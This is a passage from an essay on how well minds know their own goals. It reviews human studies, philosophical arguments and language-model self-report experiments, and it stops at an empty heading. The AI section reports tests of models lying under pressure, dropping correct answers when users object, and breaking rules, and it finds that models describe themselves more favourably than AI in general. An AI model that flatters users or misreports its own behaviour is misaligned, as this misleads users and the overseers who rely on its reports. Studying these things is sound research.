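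The observers were less accurate, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the choosers they were describing. Self-inference could therefore account for much of the choosers' accuracy, but the choosers also knew something that the observers didn't.

This extra knowledge might come from earlier house-hunting, or from a personal theory such as "I can't stand small homes". Morris and colleagues think neither explains much of it. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers with backgrounds similar to the chooser's did no better than other observers, though Morris and colleagues acknowledge that these checks aren't decisive. A chooser might also remember thinking "too much traffic" several times and infer that traffic mattered to her, as Katherine inferred from her thoughts and feelings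 that she wanted a second child. The chooser would still be inferring her weights, but from evidence the observers didn't have.

Morris and colleagues also described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The scientists' average prediction was 0.44, and senior faculty members predicted only 0.32. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three scientists. The scientists greatly underestimated how well people know their own weights, at least in this task, but they were much better at predicting how many people would identify their shortcuts correctly.

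Individual choosers' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. How people rated their own self-insight on questionnaires didn't predict how accurate they were.

The task also made self-knowledge easier than it often is, because the table named every attribute the researchers asked about. They didn't ask whether a home's position on the screen had made a difference, which would have matched the question about the stockings. People may know how they weigh the features they consider but still miss influences they would never think of as reasons. Morris and colleagues add that people may be less accurate about choices involving other people, where they may not want to know about their own biases.

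### Schools

In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) judged people's knowledge of their own choices less favorably. Their participants chose fourteen times between three imaginary high schools, using seven attributes such as graduation rates and test results. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The average correlation between these percentages and the weights the researchers estimated from the choices was 0.52 in a mixed group and 0.54 among parents of teenagers. It stayed close to 0.5 when the researchers changed some of the attributes or gave each school an overall grade.

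We can't compare these figures directly with those of Morris and colleagues, who calculated a correlation across the nine attributes for each person. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated a correlation across people for each attribute. Suppose one mother's choices give 50 per cent of the weight to graduation rates, 30 to crime and 20 to spending, and she reports 52, 28 and 20. A second mother's choices give 52, 28 and 20, and she reports 50, 30 and 20. Both mothers' reports are within two percentage points of the actual weights, and Morris and colleagues' method would give each a correlation above 0.99. But Cash and Oppenheimer's method would give a correlation of −1 for graduation rates, because the mother who reported the higher weight for them actually gave them less.

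Cash and Oppenheimer's method does have the advantage of testing whether people know how they differ from others. If all parents reported what they thought parents should care about, they would give similar answers. They might score well by the first method without knowing anything about themselves in particular, but the correlations across people would be close to zero. A correlation of about 0.5 suggests that people know something about how they differ, though some of the correlation may come from their ideas about what people like them want.

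Even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't produce a correlation of 1, because fourteen choices give only a rough estimate of someone's weights. Cash and Oppenheimer therefore simulated participants who always chose according to the weights the real participants had stated. The simulated participants' average correlations were between 0.69 and 0.79. The real participants' correlations were well below this, but some of the gap may be due to lapses of attention, which the simulated participants didn't have. The stated and estimated weights would have led to different schools in 16 to 21 per cent of the choices, so someone advising a parent from her stated priorities would often be right but would sometimes recommend a school she wouldn't have chosen.

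### Motives in stories

A person may know that she chose a home for its size but not whether ambition or a wish for company drives much of what she does. Psychologists study such broad motives with questionnaires and the Picture Story Exercise. *The implicit power motive predicts decisions in line with perceived instrumentality* describes a version in which participants look for ten seconds at each of six pictures, including one of two trapeze artists and one of a ship's captain with a passenger. They spend a few minutes writing a story about each picture, and researchers score the stories for signs of motives such as a wish to have an impact on other people.

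Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, compared the motives in people's stories with the motives they claimed. They combined 56 samples with more than 6,000 people. After correcting for measurement error, they estimated a correlation of 0.13, which means that the two measures share less than 2 per cent of their variation. The correlation was 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation (the wish for close, friendly relationships) and 0.04 for power, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

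Even this small figure may be too high. By about 2000, newly published studies no longer showed a reliable correlation. Köllner and Schultheiss suspect that many early researchers hoped to replace the laborious stories with questionnaires, and mainly published studies in which the two measures agreed.

The result for power is what we would expect from Dai's model, in which power is one of the hidden goals. But the low correlations don't show that people are unaware of their motives unless the stories and questionnaires measure the same thing, which Köllner and Schultheiss doubt. They follow the psychologist David McClelland, who held that behaviour depends on two separate systems. One is driven by feeling and makes certain experiences rewarding. The other consists of a person's values, goals and beliefs about herself. A woman might enjoy getting her way in meetings and sincerely value modesty.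 If her stories reveal the enjoyment and her questionnaire reveals the value, both results are correct.

Random error can't explain such low correlations by itself. If two measures have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, where 1 means free of random error, the correlation that researchers observe is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

If the stories had a reliability of 0.5 and the questionnaires 0.8, and people reported exactly the motives that the stories measured, the observed correlation would be about 0.63. Köllner and Schultheiss found 0.095 before correcting for measurement error.

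In three American and German studies in *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments*, the motives people claimed on questionnaires generally matched the personal goals they said they were committed to, but the motives in their stories didn't. But people reported both their goals and their questionnaire motives, so the two may agree only because people describe themselves consistently.

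A more direct way to test whether people know their own motives would be to explain what the stories measure and ask them to predict their scores. If they could, the low correlations would reflect a difference between the questions, not a lack of self-knowledge. Researchers have used this approach with implicit attitudes.

### Predicting one's own attitudes

An Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures using two keys. In one round, pictures of one social group share a key with pleasant words, and pictures of another group share a key with unpleasant words. In another round, the pairings are swapped. If someone is faster in the first arrangement, researchers infer that she has a more positive implicit attitude towards the first group. Köllner and Schultheiss cite an analysis of 126 studies that found a weak average correlation of 0.24 between test results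 and the attitudes people report. Many psychologists concluded that people aren't conscious of their implicit attitudes.

In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their results on five such tests before taking them, and people predicted the pattern well. *Awareness of implicit attitudes revisited* combines 17 exact replications, all of which the original author conducted or closely supervised. The average correlation between a person's predictions and results was 0.56 after correction. It was 0.61 in the laboratory and 0.37 online.

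So people can know more about these reactions than they put on a questionnaire. They may hold back because they don't want to appear prejudiced. *Biased by our imaginings* describes a study by Jason Nier in which people's stated racial attitudes were related to their test results when they believed the researchers could detect their true attitudes. People may also notice a moment of unease but honestly say that it doesn't reflect what they think.

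A person who predicts the pattern of her scores can still be wrong about their size. If her scores on three tests are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and she predicts 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, her predictions correlate perfectly with her scores, but each is half the true score. Goedderz (2023) reports that the people who predicted the pattern accurately also systematically underestimated their scores. This may explain why the scores often surprise people.

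Psychologists disagree about whether people make these predictions by introspection. In *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022) asked people to predict their own scores on five tests of gender stereotypes. These predictions were more accurate than those of randomly chosen other participants, so people weren't relying only on common knowledge. In *Awareness and Calibration*, people could also predict the pattern of their reactions to baked goods, which they presumably had little reason to hide.

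But people have had years to learn how they react to familiar groups and foods, so in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris gave 4,448 participants new attitudes. They pushed participants' implicit and explicit attitudes in opposite directions, so that anyone who guessed their implicit attitude from their explicit one would tend to be wrong. Participants' predictions were either unrelated to their implicit attitudes or accurate only when their implicit and explicit attitudes agreed.

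*Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* reports related experiments that measured this difference. People's predictions were associated with their implicit attitudes at 0.38 when their two attitudes agreed, but only at 0.11 when they diverged. Kurdi and colleagues conclude that people mostly infer their implicit attitudes. However, the participants had only just acquired these attitudes and had little chance to notice their own reactions.

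*A Patchier Picture Still* suggests that a defender of introspection could reply that people predict their results before they take the test, so they can't be observing how they behave on it. But they could still infer their results from how they have behaved towards the same groups in the past. Psychologists also dispute what the test measures, as *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* explains. If it doesn't measure attitudes that guide people's conduct, someone who predicts her score may not have learned much about what moves her.

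### Goals set off by words

Goal-priming experiments seemed to offer stronger evidence that people pursue goals unconsciously. In 2001 John Bargh and colleagues reported that people who had searched a puzzle for words such as "win" and "succeed" found more words in later puzzles than people who had searched for neutral words. They concluded that the first puzzle had activated a goal of doing well without the participants realising it.

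Other researchers have had mixed results. In 2013 Christine Harris and colleagues reported finding no effect when they repeated two of the experiments. In 2016 Evan Weingarten and colleagues combined 133 studies of people exposed to words related to an action or goal, and found an average effect of about 0.35 standard deviations, enough to put the average primed person ahead of about 64 per cent of unprimed people. They found little sign that unpublished failures had distorted the average. But an average across many kinds of priming doesn't show that a particular experiment would work again, and the failed replications are a reason not to rely much on the original puzzle results.

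These experiments compare groups, so they don't give a correlation between the goals people have and the goals they report. Even a reliable priming effect wouldn't show whether people were unaware of the goal itself or only of what had activated it. A participant who worked harder on the puzzles might correctly say that she wanted to do well without knowing that the earlier words had strengthened this wish, just as the students didn't know that "ocean–moon" had made them think of Tide. To show that she had a hidden goal, researchers would need to find that she adapted her behaviour to pursue something she sincerely denied wanting.

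### From features to highest goals

The table compares the main correlations. The figure for broad motives is corrected for measurement error, and the figure for implicit attitudes is also a corrected average.

| What people report | What researchers compare it with | Average correlation | How they calculate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for features of homes | Weights estimated from 100 choices | 0.80 and 0.86 | Within each person |
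| Weights for features of films | Weights estimated from 100 choices | 0.57 | Within each person |
| Weights for features of schools | Weights estimated from 14 choices | About 0.5 | Across people |
| Predicted results of implicit attitude tests | Actual results | 0.56 | Within each person |
| Broad motives | Motives in their stories | 0.13 | Across people |

The lowest figure is for broad motives, which fits Hanson's claim that people understand their middle-sized choices better than their largest ones. But we can't conclude that self-knowledge declines as goals get broader, because researchers check reports about homes against the choices those reports describe, and reports about broad motives against stories, which may measure something else. If they checked a renter's attribute weights against stories she had written about houses, the correlation might also be low.

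None of these studies measures whether people know their top-level goal. A renter may report correctly that size mattered most to her without knowing why she wants a large home. She might want room for her friends to stay, or to impress them, or just to enjoy the space, and her attribute weights could be the same in each case. The studies of broad motives don't show whether people know their top-level goal either, because they don't test whether one motive serves another. Schwartz's surveys have the same limit.

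Researchers could extend the method of Morris and colleagues by changing what a feature leads to, as the earthquake did in Yudkowsky's example. Suppose the renter says she wants a large home so that her friends can stay. The researchers could ask her to choose again between homes in a town where none of her friends could visit. Before choosing, she would predict how much less size would matter to her. An observer who had seen her earlier choices and heard her reason would predict this too. If most people in the study made more accurate predictions about themselves than observers did, that would be evidence that people have private knowledge of what they want a feature *for*.

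Researchers could then ask why she wants her friends to stay, and test that answer in the same way. Each step would be harder than the last. Researchers can easily invent a town that her friends can't visit, but they would struggle to make her believe that friendship no longer leads to whatever she thinks it is for.

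## Limits that would hold for any mind examining itself

Better experiments might show how well people know their goals, but the results would be about people. Some philosophers argue that some obstacles would remain for any mind, however clever and honest. Four such arguments bear on whether a mind can find and examine a highest goal. A fifth also bears on this question, but it depends on how human brains work.

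### Judging a goal when nothing stands above it

Suppose the woman with the soup is right that her highest goal is to be good to the people she loves, and she asks whether it is a good goal. She can judge a plan by how well it serves some purpose, but her highest goal serves no further purpose, so she can judge it only against itself or the goals beneath it. In a strict hierarchy, those lesser goals matter to her only because they serve the highest one. If they conflict with it, she has reason to revise them and keep the highest goal as it is.

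Judging a goal by its own standard can still be useful. Someone whose highest goal is happiness may notice that she is happiest when she forgets about happiness and works in her garden. Her goal then gives her a reason to stop consciously pursuing happiness, but not to doubt that it is worth having.

The philosopher Steve Petersen makes a related argument in *Machines learning values* (2020) that no system could learn its final values. A blow to the head might improve someone's goals, but we wouldn't say she had learned anything. To learn, a system must correct itself by some measure of error, which compares how things are with how they should be. If it corrects a supposedly final goal this way, it is treating that goal as a means of meeting a further standard, and that standard was its final goal all along. The chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen more than its knights, but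 only as a means to winning, a goal it did not learn. It will therefore sacrifice the queen to win.

Petersen replies that a system can learn about a final goal that starts out vague. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine's goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. The goal never changes, but the machine's beliefs about what the goal requires can improve as it learns about the person who wrote the description. Petersen thinks human goals may be similar. We could say that Scrooge, in *A Christmas Carol*, replaced the final goal of hoarding wealth with that of spreading good cheer, or that he always wanted to be happy and changed his mind about what happiness involved.

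Petersen suggests that people decide how to fill in a vague goal by looking for coherence among all their beliefs and desires, much as a host tries different seating plans until the guests get on as well as possible. Any belief or desire can be revised in the process. He accepts that we could then call coherence itself the fixed goal that the system cannot learn. That seems to concede the original argument, but a rule for revising goals need not be a further goal. Saying that someone maximises utility, for example, describes how she chooses without adding to her goals.

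Petersen also describes a decision by Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Columbia University who had an offer from Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored the two options on ten objectives. Petersen imagines a simpler version with three:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Petersen points out that people worry over such choices because they think one combination would be better for them and don't know which. He concludes that they have a further, vaguer value, something like happiness, which the combination serves. But Raiffa might have worried just as much if he was still settling his weights.

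The argument about standards holds for any mind with one highest goal. Adding another level doesn't help, as Watson's regress argument against Frankfurt illustrates. A mind with several final goals, however, can use some of them to question another. In either case, the argument concerns judging a goal, and a mind can detect a goal without judging it. To find out whether friendship is her highest goal, the woman needs evidence about what she would still want if friendship's consequences changed, but she doesn't need a standard for judging whether it deserves that place. The envelope example suggests a different difficulty. The machine can report its highest goal perfectly ("whatever the envelope says") and still have almost no idea what it wants. The same might be true of someone who could say only that she wanted her complete good.

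### Predicting one's own choice

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. Let 0 stand for red and 1 for green, and let $p$ be the prediction. The box then flashes $1-p$, so the prediction is correct only if

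$$p = 1 - p, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and there is no such colour. Anyone could build this box from ordinary parts, and a predictor with unlimited knowledge and time would still fail, because the prediction is one of the causes of what it predicts. An onlooker who keeps quiet has no such trouble. If she knows which prediction someone else has fed in, she can say which light will flash.

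A mind could be built like the box and its predictor together. Imagine a man in a restaurant who resolves to order whichever of two dishes he predicts he won't order. His prediction can't be right, however well he knows himself. But this is only one of four ways in which his order could depend on his prediction:

| What he orders | Which predictions would be correct |
|---|---|
| Fish, whatever he predicts | Fish |
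| Curry, whatever he predicts | Curry |
| The dish he predicts | Either |
| The dish he doesn't predict | Neither |

Ainslie's man at bedtime is closer to the third row, since expecting to keep his rule helps him keep it. He could be right whether he predicts that he will keep it or break it, so he can't find out what he will do merely by looking for a prediction that would come true.

One might think that the contrary diner must be hidden from himself in some way, but he can have a complete description of himself. Programmers have long known how to write a program that prints its own code. The trick also works in English:

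*Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who carries out this instruction will print the whole instruction, quotation marks included. A program can use the same trick to obtain its own code and then do calculations with it. So the diner's description of himself could include every detail of how he works, including the rule that he orders the opposite of what he predicts. He runs into trouble only when he uses the description to predict his order. If he simulates himself, the simulated diner also has to make a prediction, so it simulates another diner, and so on. Either he never arrives at a prediction or he gives up and orders without one, although he knows his aim throughout.

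Donald MacKay, in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, applies a similar argument to ordinary choices. Suppose your brain works as predictably as a clock, and an observer who knows its exact state wants to tell you whether you will choose porridge or prunes for breakfast. Once you read his prediction, your brain is no longer in the state he based it on. If he tries to allow for the effect of the prediction, he must also allow for the effect of that allowance, and so on without end. He can tell you that you are about to sneeze, because you can do nothing about it. He can also predict your breakfast correctly if he doesn't tell you the prediction.

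Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, objects that the observer could look for a prediction that already includes the effect of your reading it, instead of revising his prediction endlessly. This is like solving an equation with the unknown on both sides. On this view, you lack only information while you deliberate. Judging by the table of dishes, Fink seems right about three of the four rows and wrong about the last, where no such prediction exists.

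MacKay makes a further argument that doesn't depend on contrariness. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), he says that anyone who accepts the theory and data behind an eclipse forecast should accept the forecast, but that a forecast of your own choice may hold for onlookers without holding for you. If the observer's calculation assumes that you will believe the forecast and you don't, your disbelief isn't a mistake about the facts, because it changes them. This is persuasive about the exact state of your brain but less so about what you will choose for breakfast, since someone who has loved porridge all her life may eat it whether or not she believes the forecast.

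There are therefore some predictions that no mind can make if it has to act on them. This matters little to someone looking for her highest goal, because she can know what she wants without knowing what she will do. The exception would be a goal that changes when she notices it. A teenager might drop every taste as soon as he recognises it in himself, so whenever he said "this is what I want most", it would already be false. More often, as McGeer suggested, people who say what they care about become a little more committed to it, and so make what they said true.

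### Telling a goal from a mistake

Watching everything a mind does can fail to reveal its goals. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Stuart Armstrong, a philosopher who works on AI safety, explains why with a very simple agent called H. H can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1). Its entire behavior is to press B(0) every turn until an outsider presses a third button, X, then press B(1) every turn until the outsider presses X again, and so on.

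Suppose H runs for ten turns and the outsider presses X once, after the sixth. H presses B(0) six times and B(1) four times. Three accounts of its goal fit this conduct:

| What H wants | What X does to H | Turns on which H gets what it wants |
|---|---|---|
| To press B(0) | Overrides its will, like forced brain surgery | 6 of 10 |
| To press B(1) | Frees it from a tiresome obligation | 4 of 10 |
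| To press whichever button X has made enjoyable | Changes what it enjoys | 10 of 10 |

More observation won't help, since all three accounts predict exactly what H will do. They differ over when H is acting rationally and when something is interfering with it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalise the point. They describe a person by a goal $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns goals into conduct and contains all the person's skill, bias and error. If $\pi$ is everything the person would do in every situation, a goal and planner fit her when

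$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any goal, some planner would turn that goal into the behavior $\pi$, even if only by ignoring the goal and producing $\pi$ regardless. The woman who takes soup to her friend may want the friend to recover and be good at choosing means, or she may want the friend to stay ill and be so bad at choosing means that she always does the opposite of what would achieve her goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the second account, which most people would reject as absurdly complicated, is almost exactly as simple as the sensible one. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, written $K$. The two programs differ by only two minus signs, one that turns a good planner into a perfectly bad one and one that turns the goal into its opposite.

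Some empty accounts are about as short as any account can be. Take the account on which she wants to do exactly what she does, at every moment, and does it. Call its planner and goal $p^*$ and $R^*$. Anyone who has a fitting planner and goal can work out her conduct from them with a few extra lines of code, and anyone who has her conduct can write down the empty account with a few more. If $c$ is that small number of lines, then for every fitting pair

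$$K(p^*,R^*) \le K(\pi) + c \le K(p,R) + 2c$$

so no rival can be much simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the sensible account is considerably longer, because it must contain the exact size of each of her biases. It would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this last claim as a conjecture. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right answer took a single symbol. But the conjecture could be false and the account with the minus signs would still be there.

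Yet people do judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they can't have learned all of these from observation. One of Armstrong's readers proposed one such assumption, that people learn from repeated choices. If a toddler tries both a cricket and a cupcake, and by the fiftieth meal always takes the cupcake and smiles, we can infer that he prefers it. The proposal seems reasonable, but it assumes from the start that the toddler isn't a perfectly bad planner.

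The woman can also look inside her own mind, and sometimes this would settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob is betting with great confidence. She matches his bet. She may want his money, and have bet because her cards suggest she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by losing to him, and have bet because his confidence suggests he will win. Her move is the same either way, but anyone who could read the process that produced it would know which she wanted.

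But to read it, they would need to know what its parts stand for. Petersen illustrates the problem with a frog that snaps at a small metal ball. The frog may have been after a fly and mistaken the ball for one, or it may have been after any small dark moving thing, in which case it made no mistake. If the frog could also smell and hear its prey, and moved to another pond when the flies ran out, fewer descriptions of its aim would fit. Humans have many more such connections to the world, which rules out more descriptions, but a woman who finds the label "friendship" on her highest goal may still wonder whether it stands for her friends or for their approval.

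H is a harder case because we know everything about how it works and still can't say which button it wants to press. Another of Armstrong's readers thought that H doesn't want to press either one, any more than a retractable pen wants to leave marks on paper. Alice, unlike H, represents an outcome and picks the move she expects to bring it about. Introspection can therefore reveal goals that behavior leaves unclear only in a mind that represents its goals, and only as far as that mind can read them.

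Even someone who fully understood how her mind works may have to decide which of her motives are goals and which are faults. A man who has given up smoking could know every detail of how his craving works without learning whether it is one of his values or a malfunction that interferes with them. He needs some standard to decide, and people's standards are not very stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when an interviewer changes the order of the questions.

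### Interpreting oneself

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people never have direct access to their own goals. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he proposes that humans have a single faculty for understanding minds, which evolved for understanding other people. It has access to whatever enters the global workspace, including sights and sounds, mental images, inner speech and bodily feelings. Judgements and decisions themselves do not enter the workspace, so the faculty has to infer them from these cues, the person's circumstances and stored information about her. The inference is fast and unconscious, and she has the impression of simply knowing her own mind.

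Carruthers thinks Katherine's inference by the crib is typical, except that most people make such inferences without noticing. This would explain why participants in the choice-blindness experiments gave reasons for choices they had never made and felt no difference between those reasons and their real ones.

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich had earlier argued instead that a separate mechanism takes a belief or desire as input and produces the report that one has it. If they are right, illness or unusual development might impair people's knowledge of their own minds but not of other people's, or the reverse. They thought research on schizophrenia and autism supported this, but Carruthers interprets the same research differently. Another possible view is that people interpret themselves sometimes but not always. Morris and colleagues found that choosers knew their attribute weights better than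 observers did, but this challenges Carruthers only mildly, since he accepts that people can use private evidence such as inner speech.

Whoever is right, the dispute is about how human brains happen to work. Carruthers's argument allows that another kind of mind could have a mechanism that reads its goals from wherever it stores them. For human beings, his theory would make a highest goal harder to find than a passing want. The smoker can notice the feeling that comes with a craving, but no particular feeling marks a want as final, so the woman would have to infer from much more indirect cues that she wants friendship for its own sake.

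Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that people are reliable even about the cues. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he describes his wife remarking that he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He considers this honestly and finds no anger, but she can see it in his face, and he thinks she is usually right. He also says that many people believe they see most of the scene in front of them in sharp detail. If they stare straight ahead while someone slowly brings a playing card in from the side, they are surprised at how close to the centre it must come before they can name it.

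These cases count less against introspection than they first appear to. People who try the card test discover their mistake partly by attending to what they see, so introspection can correct some of its own errors. Schwitzgebel also chose hard questions, and few people are wrong about easier ones, such as whether they have a severe toothache. Someone can also know that she wants a cup of tea without being able to describe what wanting it is like.

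In his later essay *Self-Ignorance* (2012), Schwitzgebel says he thinks people know their trivial attitudes well, such as which flavour of ice cream they prefer, but know their attitudes much less well when their self-image is at stake. A highest goal would usually be one of the attitudes they know less well. But this too is a claim about human vanity, so it might not apply to a mind with no stake in the answer.

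### What one would want if one knew more

On some accounts, a person could report all her present wants correctly and still not know what she values. Norlin (1995) explains that "full information" accounts identify a person's good, roughly, with whatever she would choose for her own life if she completely understood her situation and the lives open to her. She would have to grasp these lives in imagination as well as intellectually. If we define a person's values in the same way, introspection can't settle what they are. A woman torn between a convent and a family, having lived neither life, may notice correctly that she longs for the convent. But she can't learn by examining herself as she is whether she would still long for it if she fully understood life there, because that is a fact about a version of her that doesn't exist.

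Loeb (1995) thinks full-information theories have survived much criticism because they appeal to two strong intuitions, one about motivation and one about knowledge. Roughly, the first is that what is good for someone should be capable of moving her, so it should depend on what she wants. The second is that people often want things because they are ignorant or mistaken, so what they would want with better information seems a better guide. Loeb still argues that these theories should be rejected, partly because a single theory can't do justice to both intuitions.

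If a woman choosing between two lives learned everything about both, she might change so much that she came to want a third, as a travelling scholar. She might find that life dreary now, and it is unclear why her informed self's wish should count as her own value. Peter Railton tries to tie the informed wish more closely to the woman who is deciding by asking what her informed self would want her *uninformed* self to want. For example, a chess master who loves difficult endgames might sensibly want a beginner to enjoy something easier.

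There may also be no standpoint from which she could know everything relevant. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, examines the ideal of a single point of view that takes in all of a person's possible lives, and Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. One difficulty is that some lives depend on ignorance. The experience of living contentedly in a remote village may include never having wondered about life elsewhere, and an adviser who remembers other lives can't have that experience while comparing them. Related theories still have supporters, including Fumagalli, in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*.

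If values are what a mind would want with full information, then any mind that lacks some of that information may be wrong about its values. This limit follows from the definition, and philosophers who define values this way are mostly asking what would be good for a person. Someone looking for her highest goal may instead be asking what guides her now. A miser's highest goal could be money even if he would lose interest in it if he were better informed.

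Onlookers haven't seen what she would want if she were informed, so they are no better placed than she is. In one respect they are worse placed, because she can get some of the missing information herself. She would learn more about what she would want in the convent from a month there as a guest than from another month of examining her longing at home.

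## What language models can report about their own preferences

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Researchers can train a preference into the model, check that it governs the model's choices, and compare it with what the model outputs when they ask about it. They can't give a woman a longing for convent life to see whether she notices it. With people, they have to estimate a preference from choices and usually can't tell where it came from.

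Philosophers disagree about whether a language model wants anything, but the experiments don't depend on the answer. Here, a model "prefers" one flat to another if it reliably chooses that flat over the other. Its "report" is the text it produces when someone asks about its choices.

### Preferences made to order

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran this experiment on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI models from 2024 that newer ones have since superseded. They invented 100 customers with familiar names, each facing a different kind of choice. Macbeth always chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and the researchers gave each customer a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. Macbeth was therefore as likely to prefer a small flat with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings.

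Each customer chose the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers fine-tuned both models (trained them further) on 50 choices by each customer. Each example showed two options and the one that Macbeth would pick, but never the weights.

To check that the training had worked, the researchers had each model make 50 new choices for each customer and estimated the weights it was using. The estimates correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate sessions, the researchers asked the models to imagine being Macbeth, consider two flats, and state how heavily they were weighing each attribute without stating a choice. The models therefore had no choices from which to infer their weights. Their reports still correlated with the weights they were using, at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

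Some ordinary tastes might have survived the training, so a model could do fairly well by guessing what most buyers want. To check this, the researchers put the same questions to the models before fine-tuning. Those answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' preference weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so guessing explains very little of the result.

A correlation of about 0.5 doesn't require precise knowledge, however. Suppose the weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, and a model reports only whether each attribute counts for or against an option. If it is right about a share $q$ of the attributes, the correlation will be

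$$r = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\,(2q-1)$$

A model that was right about 81 per cent of the directions, and reported nothing about the sizes, would score 0.54.

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report more accurately by showing them the correct weights for half the customers. They tested the models on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped with preferences that the researchers hadn't trained into the models. When the models chose for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying breakfast cereal, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

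These figures approach the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one of their studies of people choosing homes, which had much the same design. But Plunkett and colleagues pooled all the customers' weights, while Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person.

The models that Plunkett and colleagues tested were describing the taste of a character they were imitating. A personal shopper who had seen fifty of a client's purchases could describe the client's taste without examining her own mind. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models looked inward. The training that gave a model its preference weights might also have disposed it to state them.

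### Answers that describe AI models in general

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked whether a model's account of its own behaviour is about that model at all. They used nine existing tests of behaviours such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, with a separate rate for each academic subject. They measured such rates for twelve versions of models from six companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and then tried to predict them in several ways. A prediction scored well if it identified the situations where the behaviour was more common.

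| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its answers about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answers about itself, after seeing its results in other situations | 0.19 |
| Its answers about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answers about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.28 |
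| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself did not. Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour. The answers correlated with the model's own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25. Nisbett and Bellows had found something similar in people. Their participants' accounts of how they had judged a job applicant closely matched the guesses of people who had never read her file.

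If all models behaved alike, a general answer would be the best one available. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the behaviour was specific to each model. Let $r_{\text{pool}}$ be the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and let $c$ be the highest correlation that random error in the measurements would allow. The share specific to the model is then

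$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

This share was only about 0.04 on a test of ability, because models do badly on the same subjects. It reached about 0.97 on tests of whether a model keeps to a policy while carrying out a task, so there was plenty about itself for a model to predict. On two of the tests with the largest shares, models predicted better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI in general (0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02). But other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did on the first test (0.24), and about as well on the second (0.21).

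The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that they gave more favorable estimates than they did for AI agents in general. When a high rate would be harmful, they estimated their own rate about 15 percentage points lower, and on the test of ability they estimated their own scores higher. Schwitzgebel's point about self-image therefore seems to apply to language models too, although their bias presumably comes from training rather than vanity.

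Larger and newer models weren't noticeably better at describing themselves. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the most advanced models' self-descriptions scored 0.02 higher than those of smaller models, with an uncertainty range of −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. The advanced models did seem better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but their predictions matched the smaller models' behavior about as well as their own.

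Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they were trained on, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. This is a milder version of the contrary diner's problem, since learning about the behaviour alters it.

### Whether the two findings conflict

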